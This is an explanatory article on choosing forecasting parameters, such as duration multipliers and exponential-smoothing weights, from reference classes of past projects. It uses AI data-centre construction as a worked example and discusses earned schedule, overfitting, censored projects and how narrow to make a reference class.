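# Choosing forecasting parameters from analogous projects when few reference cases exist

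## Where a forecasting parameter comes from

Many forecasts come from a formula that takes what the forecaster knows about a project and returns a date, a cost or a probability. Most such formulas contain at least one number that nobody can look up, such as the factor by which projects of a certain kind overrun their schedules, the speed at which buyers take up a new product, or the chance that a research effort succeeds in its first year. A number that the forecaster must set before the formula gives an answer is called a tuning parameter. Forecasters usually set it by looking at how earlier projects turned out. They can use every earlier project on record or only the few that resemble the current one, and the two choices often give different values.

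Take a developer who announces that a new AI data centre, a building full of specialised chips for training and running AI models, will take 24 months from the start of construction to operation. The plan is not absurd. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a tracking page from a nonprofit research institute, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But the spread is wide: GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range as just over one year to about 3.6. A forecaster who doubts the developer might use the simplest formula there is:

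forecast duration = duration multiplier × planned duration

The duration multiplier is actual duration divided by planned duration. If it is 1.0, the site takes the 24 months the developer planned, and if it is 1.5, the site takes 36 months. The forecaster has to estimate the multiplier before the actual duration is known.

### Three sources for one number

One source is every construction project on record. *The Data Center Delivery Problem*, a white paper from the forecasting company nPlan, draws on 750,000 past project schedules. The review *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. These averages correspond to multipliers of 1.23, 1.45 and 1.74, which would extend the 24-month plan to about 30, 35 and 42 months. Dams and hydroelectric plants overlap a good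 deal, so some of the gap between their averages is probably due to which projects each study counted.

A parameter can also come from other data centres. Atif Ansar, co-founder of the scheduling-software firm Foresight Works, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten data centres run late and that the average delay is 34%. Applying that delay gives a forecast of 32 months. (If the 34% covers only the late ones, the multiplier for all data centres falls to about 1.31.) His figures call for some caution because his firm sells a remedy for late schedules. Individual sites can overrun by much more. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, followed a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, whose developer promised the first phase in 4 months and needed 10 or 11. The multiplier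 is about 2.6, yet Knuhtsen and colleagues still call the build very fast by industry standards. A duration multiplier measures how realistic the plan was, so even a fast build has a high multiplier if its plan was far too short.

The forecaster can also wait and watch the project itself. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the start of land clearing, the first sign of live electrical load and the arrival of one gigawatt of power. If the plan put the roof on in month 12 and the images show it finished in month 15, the project has taken 1.25 times as long as planned. At that pace, a 24-month project would take 30 months. Epoch's method also has a tuning parameter. By default, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and it moves the date later if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

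Observing a site has the advantage of not relying on what the developer says. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* reports that OpenAI and its partners insist their Texas sites are on schedule, while satellite images of one of them, planned at 1.2 gigawatts, show a single building under construction. Early progress can also mislead. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes a campus in Abilene, Texas, where the first two buildings went from vertical construction to operation in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. A forecaster who trusted that record would have believed the developer's plan to finish the next two in 12 months as well, but in June 2026, about 15 months in, they were still not online.

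### Fitting the multiplier

To say that one multiplier "works better" than another, the forecaster needs a measure of error. A common choice is the mean absolute percentage error: for each past project, take the gap between forecast and actual duration, ignore its sign, divide by the actual duration, and then average over the projects. With two sites:

- Site A: forecast 30 months, actual 40 months, error 10/40 = 25%.
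- Site B: forecast 33 months, actual 30 months, error 3/30 = 10%.

The mean absolute percentage error is 17.5%.

Fitting a parameter means trying values on past projects and keeping the one with the lowest error. The global fit is the value with the lowest error across all recorded projects, including roads, dams and data centres. A reference class is a set of past projects judged similar to the one being forecast, here perhaps large AI data centres in the United States. The class fit is the value with the lowest error on that set alone.

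This example class is fit on five sites. Four are invented, with multipliers of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the fifth is the Nebius phase, with a multiplier of 2.6.

| Multiplier tried | Mean absolute percentage error over the five sites | What the 24-month plan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.1% | 24.0 months |
| 1.1 | 18.3% | 26.4 months |
| 1.2 | 18.1% | 28.8 months |
| 1.3 | 21.3% | 31.2 months |
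| 1.44 (the plain average) | 30.1% | 34.6 months |

The class fit is 1.2, but five sites are barely enough to distinguish it from 1.1, and the difference amounts to more than two months on the new project. The plain average performs badly because one extreme site raises it, and because this measure penalizes long forecasts more than short ones. The error is capped at 100% only when a forecast is too short.

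Without the Nebius phase, the best value drops to 1.1. Part of the problem in New Jersey was late deliveries from a few suppliers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same at a new site in another state. Overfitting means choosing a value that fits accidents like this and so predicts new projects worse. It gets worse as the class shrinks. A class containing only the Nebius phase would have a class fit of 2.6 and zero error, and that value would turn a two-year plan into a forecast of more than five years.

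Using every project on record reduces overfitting, but it can mix projects whose parameters really differ. This heterogeneity remains however well each project is measured. Epoch's dates, for example, are approximate because new images and filings arrive irregularly. Better images would fix that, but an experienced builder and a newcomer would still need different multipliers. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who track the industry for the research firm SemiAnalysis, find delays concentrated among speculative announcements, inexperienced developers and sites with permit problems. Their end-of-2026 forecast for the capacity that the largest cloud companies build for themselves moved by only about 1% in six months.

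Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), a summary of a white paper with Ansar as lead author, reports that up to half of planned sites are running late. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, relays a similar estimate from the firm Currence, which tracks 777 announced sites and found that more than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its date. Knuhtsen and colleagues criticise another such estimate for relying on announcements, many from developers with no equipment on order. Much of the disagreement is about which projects belong in the reference class. The share of sites that are late is also not enough to set a multiplier, because it doesn't measure how late they are.

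A global fit can also become outdated. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from a satellite-monitoring vendor, covers 138 US projects scheduled for 2025 and reports a median build time five months shorter than older baselines. SynMax measured build times, not overruns against plan, so the multiplier may have changed less than build times did, or not at all if developers shortened their plans to match.

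### The inside view and the outside view

The case for looking at other projects goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information is evidence about the case itself, such as the data centre's site, contractor and power contract. Distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. People rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, even when they have both, and Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting underestimates the "planning fallacy". They called working from the project's details an internal approach and treating the project as one of many an external approach. These are now usually called the inside view and the outside view.

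Their explanation of why the inside view gives estimates that are too short is partly arithmetic. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike happens, the weather holds, and so on. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 65%. Planners who add a margin for slippage tend to add too little because they anchor on their original estimate. A planner taking the outside view skips the list of problems and estimates from how long such projects usually last.

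Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that the choice of units matters. Development projects in different technologies are much easier to compare by percentage cost overrun than by cost, because the overrun depends on how realistic planners are. The same reasoning favours a duration multiplier over a duration in months, because even projects as different as a dam and a data centre each have a planned schedule.

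Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to use the singular information too. Their procedure starts from the class average and moves towards the case-specific estimate by a fraction that depends on how well such estimates have predicted past outcomes. One rough way to get the fraction is to estimate how often the expert could correctly say which of two cases will come out higher, double that proportion and subtract one. Suppose early progress at the data centre suggests a multiplier of 1.0, the class average is 1.34, and the expert would order 80% of pairs correctly. The fraction is 0.6, the corrected multiplier is 1.34 − 0.6 × 0.34, or about 1.14, and the forecast is 27 months. Kahneman and Tversky offered this procedure as a suggestion for better practice and said that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

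The planning researcher Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a working method called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, for instance how many projects overran by 10%, by 30%, by 50%.
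3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the difference with a story of Kahneman's. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it needed between 18 and 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team took eight years. An average multiplier leaves out abandoned projects like those 40%, because they have no actual duration.

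### Correcting a forecast and setting a parameter

Governments have mostly used reference classes to correct forecasts that others have already made, and the correction is called an uplift. Flyvbjerg derived uplifts for British road schemes from the distribution of cost overruns on 172 completed projects. A sponsor who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget adds 15%, and one who accepts a 20% chance adds 32%, so a £100 million estimate becomes £115 million or £132 million. The uplift depends on the stage at which planners made the estimate, but not on how they made it. The UK Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* describes uplifts estimated by comparing final outcomes with the estimates made at different approval points.

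A tuning parameter does its work earlier, inside the formula that produces the forecast. With the bare formula used so far the arithmetic is the same either way. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, define schedule overrun as actual minus estimated time, divided by estimated time, and that is just the duration multiplier minus one. The two uses come apart once the formula takes in anything else. Say the forecaster returns to the data centre in month 9, finds it on schedule with 15 months of planned work left, and now uses

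forecast duration = time elapsed + multiplier × planned time remaining

At 1.34 this formula gives 29 months, whereas a 34% uplift on the original plan gave 32. But 1.34 describes whole projects, and this formula needs a value fitted to the part of past projects that came after the same point. The right parameter depends on the formula, so the forecaster has to fit it to the analogous projects for that formula. A duration multiplier is the simplest such parameter. The forecaster also has to choose a parameter for exponential smoothing, which weighs a project's recent progress against its earlier progress and the plan.

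### Relevance against numbers

Flyvbjerg's first step requires a reference class that is both broad and narrow, which is difficult to find. Kahneman and Tversky had already described this difficulty in forecasting a book's sales. The class of all novels has a well-measured distribution but may be too mixed to be much use to a publisher. Earlier books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there are only a few of them, and the new book's sales may well fall outside their range.

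The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum for a reference class at 20 to 30 projects. In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose 25 projects as a compromise between statistical validity and the work of searching archives, and compared them with 863 similar projects. They then excluded projects that started before 1993, when the government changed how it estimated risk, and their check of the earliest cost estimates used 18 projects. Each exclusion made the reference class more relevant but the estimate less reliable.

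For the 24-month data centre, reference cases run out faster as the class narrows. There are hundreds of thousands of construction projects, but SynMax had only 138 recent US data centres. Almost no finished sites remain if the class is restricted to gigawatt campuses that generate their own power, as Abilene does. A narrower class resembles the new project more closely but leaves fewer cases for fitting the parameter, and past some point the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in relevance. That point depends on how much projects really differ and how noisy each one is, and statisticians can express this trade-off as a formula.

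## Fitting a smoothing parameter to completed projects

At month 9 of the data centre, the forecaster stretched the planned time remaining by a multiplier borrowed from other projects. The site's own progress over those nine months is also some evidence about the pace of the rest. *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2017) introduces a formula that weighs a project's recent pace against its earlier pace and its plan. A single number between 0 and 1 sets the weights, and a forecaster can take that number from similar finished projects.

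### Earned schedule

The formula needs a measure of how far along a project is other than elapsed time, which overstates the progress of a late project. Earned value management, which *Earned Schedule min-max* (Ballesteros-Pérez, Sanz-Ablanedo and colleagues, 2019) traces to the US Department of Defense in the 1960s, keeps three running totals. Planned value is the amount the project was planned to have spent by now. Actual cost is the amount it has spent. Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work finished so far, regardless of its actual cost.

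Earned schedule, a measure that Lipke proposed in 2003, converts earned value into time. It is the point in the plan at which planned value equals today's earned value. If that point falls between the ends of months N and N+1, a straight line between the two gives

earned schedule = N + (earned value − planned value at N) / (planned value at N+1 − planned value at N)

Take an invented project with a plan of 10 months and a budget of $100 million. Its first four months look like this:

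| Month | Planned value ($m) | Earned value ($m) | Earned schedule (months) | Gain in earned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 13 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 23 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

At the end of month 4, the project has finished work worth $15 million. The plan reaches $13 million at month 3 and $23 million at month 4, so it passes $15 million a fifth of the way through the fourth month, and earned schedule is 3.2 months. The last column shows the project's pace, which is how many months of planned work it completed in each month of real time. A project that keeps exactly to its plan has a pace of 1.0 every month.

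Comparing the money totals directly would make the project look further behind. At month 4, earned value is only 65% of planned value, while earned schedule is 80% of elapsed time, because planned spending is speeding up and a short delay therefore leaves a large gap in dollars. The money ratio also becomes an unreliable measure of delay near the end. Planned value stays at $100 million after the planned finish date, and earned value climbs towards that figure, so a project that finishes a year late still ends with a ratio of 1.

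Earned schedule also has a weakness, because it counts all finished work by its budget, while a project's duration depends on the order of its activities. Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues make this point when explaining why earned value management forecasts cost better than time. A team can raise earned schedule by finishing expensive work that no other activity depends on.

### The smoothed rate of progress

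Most forecasts built on earned schedule have the same shape:

forecast duration = time elapsed + (planned duration − earned schedule) / T

The term in brackets is the planned work still to do, in months, and T is the pace the forecaster expects from the team. The multiplier on the remaining time in the data-centre formula was 1/T. The older methods differ mainly in the value they use for T. One sets it to 1, the planned pace, and another sets it to the average pace so far, which is earned schedule divided by elapsed time.

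Exponential smoothing is a way of averaging a series so that each observation counts for less as it gets older. Applied to a project's pace, it gives

T(t) = b × latest gain in earned schedule + (1 − b) × T(t − 1)

where b is the smoothing parameter and T(0) = 1, the planned pace. With b = 0.2, the invented project's T goes from 1 to 0.96 after the first month (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1), then to 0.908, 0.906 and 0.885. There are 6.8 months of planned work left, so the forecast is 4 + 6.8/0.885, or about 11.7 months. The next table sets this beside other values of b, and shows how the forecasts would change if the fourth month had gone badly, with a gain of 0.5 in place of 0.8.

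| b | T after month 4 | Forecast duration | Forecast if month 4 had gained only 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 10.8 months | 11.1 months |
| 0.2 | 0.885 | 11.7 months | 12.6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.825 | 12.2 months | 14.5 months |
| 1 | 0.800 | 12.5 months | 18.2 months |

At b = 0, the forecast adds the project's current delay of 0.8 months to the plan and assumes the remaining work will go at the planned speed, whatever the pace so far. At b = 1, only the latest month's pace counts, so one bad month adds almost six months to the forecast, and a month with no progress gives no finite forecast. Using the average pace so far also gives 12.5 months on the original figures, because the latest month happened to match the average. After the bad fourth month, the average gives 13.8 months, well below the 18.2 months forecast at b = 1.

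The version of the method that Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues list smooths two trends, one for earned schedule and one for elapsed time, and divides the first by the second to get the pace. With monthly reports the second trend is always 1, so the formula above can leave it out. The second trend matters when reports come at uneven intervals. A project that gains 1.6 months of earned schedule over a two-month gap is running at 0.8 of its planned pace, but leaving out the second trend would give 1.6.

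The same method works for cost. The forecast is the money spent so far plus the expected cost of the unfinished work, which is its budget divided by a smoothed ratio of value earned to money spent. Suppose the invented project has spent $18 million by month 4 and has $85 million of budgeted work left. In the last month it spent $7.75 million and earned $6.2 million of value, a ratio of 0.8. At b = 0, the remaining work is expected to cost its budgeted amount, so the forecast total is $103 million. At b = 1, the remaining budget is divided by 0.8, and the total is about $124 million.

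### What the parameter measures

Some of the month-to-month change in a project's pace is noise, such as a week of rain or an invoice booked late, and has no bearing on the next month. Other changes last, as when a good subcontractor leaves. The textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing* writes the new level as the old level plus a fraction, b, of the latest forecast error. b should be small if errors are mostly noise and large if they mostly reflect lasting shifts, so the chapter recommends a value between the extremes for data that contain both.

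In the simplest statistical model of this kind, where the true pace drifts at random and each month's reading adds independent noise, the best long-run b has an exact relation to the two sources of movement:

b² / (1 − b) = variance of the lasting shifts / variance of the noise

The right b is 0.2 when the variance of the shifts is a twentieth of the variance of the noise, and 0.5 when it is half. Because b depends on this ratio, we have some reason to expect similar projects to share a value. Outdoor construction with irregular deliveries probably has noisier months than factory work, and so would need a lower b even if both kinds of project overran by the same amount.

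But T starts from the plan, so b also sets how fast the forecaster abandons the plan. After t months the plan still has a weight of (1 − b)^t, which after four months is 41% at b = 0.2 and 6% at b = 0.5. A project that runs at a steady 0.8 of its planned pace has no lasting shifts in pace, so the relation above implies a b near zero. Yet b = 1 gives the best forecasts, because the plan was wrong from the start and b = 1 drops it at once. A high fitted value can therefore mean that this kind of project has lasting shifts in pace, or only that its planners are optimistic.

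A different starting value changes the forecasts considerably. Martens and Vanhoucke, in *Using exponential smoothing to integrate the impact of corrective actions*, write the general smoothing formula with the first observation as its starting value. If the invented project starts from its first month's gain of 0.8, every b from 0 to 1 gives a forecast between about 12.4 and 12.5 months, and b = 0 no longer corresponds to the planned pace. A forecaster could also take the starting value from a reference class. The 34% average delay for data centres would put T(0) at 1/1.34, or about 0.75, and the forecasts for b = 0, 0.2 and 0.5 would become 13.1, 12.7 and 12.4 months. The starting value then corrects directly for the plan's optimism, and b only has to account for changes of pace. A b fitted with one starting value is therefore not the right b for another.

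### Where to get b

Batselier and Vanhoucke distinguished two ways to set the smoothing parameter b, which Martens and Vanhoucke describe as a static and a dynamic viewpoint. In the static viewpoint, b stays the same for the whole project. The forecaster has to set it before the project has much history, and the two obvious options are a global fit and a class fit.

Under the dynamic viewpoint, b can change from one period to the next. Sometimes the project manager changes it by judgement. After replacing a failing contractor, for example, a manager can raise b for a while because older progress is a poor guide. Martens and Vanhoucke later proposed a rule that uses a separate value of b for periods after a corrective action, and tested it on eight projects. In *Improving Project Estimates at Completion through Progress-Based Performance Factors*, Ottaviani, De Marco and colleagues let the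 expected pace itself vary with the project's progress, and tested this on 65 construction projects.

The forecaster can also choose b from the project's own data, which is the dynamic option that Batselier and Vanhoucke applied. A simple rule of that type is to pick, each month, the b that would have predicted the gains so far with the smallest average miss. On the invented project's four gains, b = 0 misses by 0.20 on average, 0.2 by 0.144, 0.5 by 0.138 and 1 by 0.150. The best value is 0.5, but by so little that the choice is close to arbitrary, and the three best values give forecasts up to 0.8 months apart. From four months of data, the forecaster can tell that the plan was too fast, but not much about how quickly to update. The practical reason to borrow b from finished projects is that by the time the current project has enough history to settle the choice, most of the useful forecasts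 have already been made.

### Fitting b to a class

The fitting needs the whole history of each past project, not only its planned and final durations:

1. For every completed project in the class, compute earned schedule at each reporting date and take the gains.
2. Choose a grid of candidate values for b. Martens and Vanhoucke used steps of 0.1 from 0.1 to 1. It is worth adding 0, so that the planned pace is also a candidate.
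3. For each project and each b, make the forecast that the formula would have given at every reporting date before completion, using only the data available at that date.
4. Compute the mean absolute percentage error over those dates. This gives one error per project for each b.
5. Average those errors over the class, so that each project counts equally however many reports it filed.
6. Keep the b with the lowest average.

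This example uses a reference class of three invented projects, each planned to take four months. Project A ran at a steady 0.8 of its planned pace and took 5 months. Project B lost half of its first month, then kept to plan and took 4.5 months. Project C completed 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 months of planned work in successive months, and took 6 months.

| b | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Class average |
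|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.0% | 4.1% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

The best fit for the class is b = 0.5, although it is not the best value for any of the three projects. Projects A and C were slow throughout, so a high b fits both. Project B's bad month was an accident, and a forecaster who extrapolated from it with b = 1 would have predicted 8 months for a project that took 4.5.

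The average error over the class is 7.2%, against 9.1% for the planned pace, but this comparison is misleading because the forecaster chose b and measured its error on the same three projects. Suppose the forecaster instead fits b to two of them and forecasts the third. The best value is 0.2 without A, 1 without B and 0 without C, and the errors on the projects left out are 7.0%, 19.4% and 17.3%. Their average is 14.6%, which is about twice the fitted error and also worse than the error for the planned pace, which needs no fitting. Three projects are an extreme case, but any class fit scored on its own members has this bias to some degree.

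The error measure also affects the result. In *Stability and accuracy of deterministic project duration forecasting methods*, Barrientos-Orellana, Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues (2022) object that average percentage errors can hide an occasional very bad forecast, and they also report mean squared errors, which give large misses more weight. People who plan around a forecast may also care about its stability, since a high b makes the expected finish date jump with every report. Stability is worthless on its own, though, because a forecaster can achieve it perfectly by repeating the planned duration every month, as Barrientos-Orellana and colleagues note.

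### The test on 23 projects

Batselier and Vanhoucke tested their method on 23 real projects. In their abstract, they report a "considerable" overall improvement on the most accurate earlier methods, for both time and cost, "especially when incorporating" reference classes. This supports fitting to similar projects, but the abstract doesn't show how much a class fit gains over a global one. It also gives no error percentages and doesn't describe the classes or their sizes. Nor do Batselier and Vanhoucke say there whether they chose b on the same projects they used to score it.

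With so few projects, the value of the result could depend on whether Batselier and Vanhoucke tested each b on projects they hadn't used to fit it. An even split of the 23 projects into three classes would put seven or eight in each, far below the usual minimum of 20 to 30 for a reference class. If they fitted b to each class and scored it on the same projects, some of the improvement is overfitting, which would inflate the class results more than those of a global fit because each class has fewer projects. If they held projects out, the result is much stronger.

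Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues later called the gain "marginal" and added that it requires a subjective parameter that forecasters may not always be able to calibrate. Barrientos-Orellana and colleagues, including Vanhoucke, also described it as just marginal. The two papers differ on which method Batselier and Vanhoucke used for comparison. In the 2019 paper it is the planned-pace forecast, the same as b = 0 with a start at 1. In the 2022 paper it is apparently a forecast that divides the remaining work by a combined index of schedule and cost performance. On the invented project, these give 10.8 and 14.2 months. The planned pace is more likely, since Batselier and Vanhoucke's abstract mentions the most accurate known methods, and the planned pace had come first among nine methods in their earlier comparison on 23 real projects.

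"Considerable" and "marginal" could both be fair if the later authors were referring to the basic method for forecasting time, and most of the improvement came from the reference classes or the cost forecasts. This is a guess, but if it is right, the missing details about the classes matter even more.

On these projects, assuming that the rest would go to plan worked better than the standard ways of extrapolating. This is surprising because projects often run late, so extrapolating a slow start should help. Perhaps managers catch up after a bad start, or perhaps much early slippage is noise. Either way, the best b for such projects is probably low, and Martens and Vanhoucke say that the low value they found for ordinary periods, 0.1, is in line with the 2017 results.

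When the value of b fitted to all projects is low, fitting b separately for a class of projects can improve forecasts less. For the invented project, b = 0.1 gives a forecast of 11.3 months. Using a class value of 0.2 would raise it to 11.7, a change of 3 to 4%, and could not reduce the error at that point in the project by more than that change. Fitting by class can make a large difference only for kinds of project whose b is far from the general value, such as those where a slow start nearly always continues.

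Broader comparisons give conflicting results on whether smoothing helps. Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues compared 26 methods, including this one, on 4,100 simulated projects and on real ones. The best methods they name are three planned-pace forecasts and two new variants of their own, which also assume the planned pace and do slightly better. Khamooshi and Abdi found in 2017 that smoothed forecasts were the most accurate on a different set of 19 real projects. Simulations should carry less weight on this point than real projects. If a simulation draws each activity's duration independently, a slow start does not make later delays more likely, so b = 0 is bound to perform best. In a real project, the same crew and suppliers often cause several delays.

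Batselier's dissertation, *Empirical evaluation of existing and novel approaches for project forecasting and control* (2016), contains six studies, and the sixth covers the smoothing method. The fifth compares ordinary reference class forecasting with forecasts from earned value management and from Monte Carlo simulation, and finds reference class forecasting the most accurate for both time and cost. This is good evidence that similar projects provide useful information about how far a plan will slip. The study does not test whether they also show how fast to update the forecast once work has begun, so it is not evidence about b.

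Fitting b to completed projects is harder than calculating their overruns because it needs more data. An overrun can be calculated from a project's planned and actual durations, and archives often hold both. Fitting b also takes the planned spending curve and a progress report for every period, which few organisations keep for long after a project closes. Martens and Vanhoucke followed their projects in real time to get such records. They leave finding the right smoothing values for different types of project to future work, when more data are available.

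## Choosing which past projects to use, and how many

Before fitting a parameter to similar projects, the forecaster has to decide which projects are similar. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no instructions for this beyond using similar cases. Later writers have mostly left it to judgement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice part art and part science, and says it is harder when the new project depends on new technology. It also warns that finding good projects with valid data takes more time than any other step.

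### Listing candidates before looking at outcomes

A forecaster who already knows how past projects turned out can get almost any parameter by choosing among them. The five data centres in the earlier example gave a multiplier of 1.2 with the New Jersey site and 1.1 without it. There is always some reason to drop a site like that: it is in the wrong state, or it serves the wrong kind of customer, or its developer promised a schedule that nobody else would have promised. Some of these reasons may be good, but a forecaster who thinks of them after seeing the multiplier of 2.6 can't easily tell which. A safer order is:

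1. List every candidate from a record that someone made when the projects started, such as building permits or grant awards.
2. Fix the criteria of similarity, using only features that the current project already shows.
3. Keep the candidates that failed, stalled or are still under way.
4. Narrow the list by applying the criteria, and note how many projects each one removes.
5. Look up the outcomes and fit the parameter.

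Cantarelli and colleagues advise starting with a large pool of past projects and narrowing it afterwards. They draw on a warning by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) that people otherwise pick too few cases, or cases that are too favourable.

The second step rules out criteria such as "well managed", which people tend to judge by results. It also determines which failed projects to include. A data centre in month 9 already has its land and permits, so the forecaster can leave out sites whose developers gave up before breaking ground, but has to include sites that stalled after month 9 because the current one could still stall too.

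Working from a record also avoids relying on memory. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) cites research showing that people choose analogies because the cases are recent or easy to recall, and that the first ones they think of continue to influence them even after they find better ones. The paper also describes a forecast of satellite television subscriptions for 1994 to 1999. Managers had to judge whether take-up would look more like that of colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and they chose cable. The forecast gave promising results on five later observations, but the managers had only two candidates to choose from.

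Criteria fixed in advance can still be wrong. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026), a post about a study of US mass transit projects, describes an alternative to the usual categories such as "light rail" and "metro". The study used a clustering algorithm to group projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock, but not by cost or schedule. Different groupings gave different uplifts, though the post doesn't give the size of the differences. It sensibly recommends trying more than one defensible grouping and reporting how much the uplift changes. For example, a forecast should tell readers if its multiplier rises from 1.2 to 1.5 when the reference class changes from "large US data centres" to "data centres by first-time developers".

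A forecaster with enough data can also test the criteria. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* reports that one earlier scheme for company sales growth set up 55 classes, from eleven size ranges and five time horizons, without justifying or testing them. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) tests its classes out of sample, meaning on cases not used to build the forecast, but it draws on company data from 1950 to 2019, and few project forecasters have records that long.

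### How missing failures bias a parameter

Unfinished projects are easy to leave out because they have no final duration. Suppose ten data centres all started 36 months ago, each with a 24-month plan. Six have finished, with multipliers of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and four are still under construction. The median of the six is 1.25, which gives a forecast of 30 months for a new 24-month plan. But the other four will all have multipliers above 1.5, so the median of all ten is 1.45 whatever their final durations, and the forecast is about 35 months.

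Statisticians call the four unfinished sites censored. The forecaster can find the median knowing only that these sites' durations will exceed it, but needs their final durations to calculate the average. The bias is worst in a young, fast-growing industry, such as AI data centres, because most of its projects started recently and only the quick ones have had time to finish.

If developers cancel two of the four sites, those two will never have a multiplier. The forecaster then needs both the chance that a project finishes, which is at most 80% here, and a multiplier for those that do. Kahneman's curriculum team also needed both, since 40% of comparable teams had given up.

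Leaving out failures distorts a probability even more. Suppose twenty research teams attack the same kind of problem and two of them succeed in their first year. The first-trial probability, which is the chance of success assigned to the first year before any failures, should be about 10%. But a history of the field might mention only eight of the teams, the five that eventually succeeded and three famous failures. A forecaster who works from that history would get two in eight, or 25%.

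The fitting procedure scores each value of the smoothing parameter b by how well it forecasts a project's final duration, which an abandoned project doesn't have. The forecaster can still use an abandoned project's monthly reports by scoring b on how well it predicts the next month's gain. These projects are probably worth the extra work, because many of them must have slowed down and never recovered, a pattern that favours a high b.

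Forecasters often leave out very late projects that did finish, because these look like outliers. In the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier argue for keeping them, because extreme overruns usually come from several problems at once, not a single catastrophe. Among the hydroelectric dams in their data, the average cost overrun was 96%, the median was 32%, and the worst was 5,142%. A forecaster worried about such a project can keep it in the class and use the median, which depends on the rank of its overrun, not the size.

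### How narrow to make the class

The most direct evidence on narrowing a reference class comes from a preliminary paper by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties best identify similar projects, then used the top six, singly and in combination, to divide 52 real projects into reference classes. They derived an uplift from each class and applied it to the original estimates of the projects in that class. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

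| Properties used to define similarity | Gain for time | Gain for cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Narrower classes performed better up to five shared properties, and Servranckx and colleagues conclude that the greater similarity outweighed the loss of cases. The slight decline at six properties is too small to mean much with 52 projects. If the averages cover all combinations of the six properties, the five-property result is also an average over six different sets of properties, while the six-property result comes from only one.

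The gains continued for surprisingly long. Even if each property had only two levels, five properties would make 32 possible classes, with fewer than two projects per class on average. Either most projects fell into a few classes, or many forecasts relied on one or two past cases. The preliminary paper gives no class sizes, so it is hard to know which. It also has no row for zero properties, which would show the result of using a single uplift from all 52 projects. Without that row, the table shows that narrow classes beat broad ones, but not how much any class improves on that single uplift.

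The journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), is more cautious. It confirms that accuracy rises with the number of properties, but adds that the classes shrink and the results become less reliable. Its accuracy figures come from cross-validation, a form of out-of-sample testing, so simple overfitting is a less likely explanation of the gain. Servranckx and colleagues also found that the result depends on which properties are combined, so a forecaster can't simply use any five.

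Servranckx and colleagues also tried calculating the uplift in a way that accounted for the variance of past errors. This made the forecasts worse than the original estimates. For time, they were worse by 9.15 points when projects were matched on one property and by 3.60 points when matched on six. The researchers suspect that the method corrected too much. The smaller loss in narrower classes fits this explanation, since similar projects should have less varied errors.

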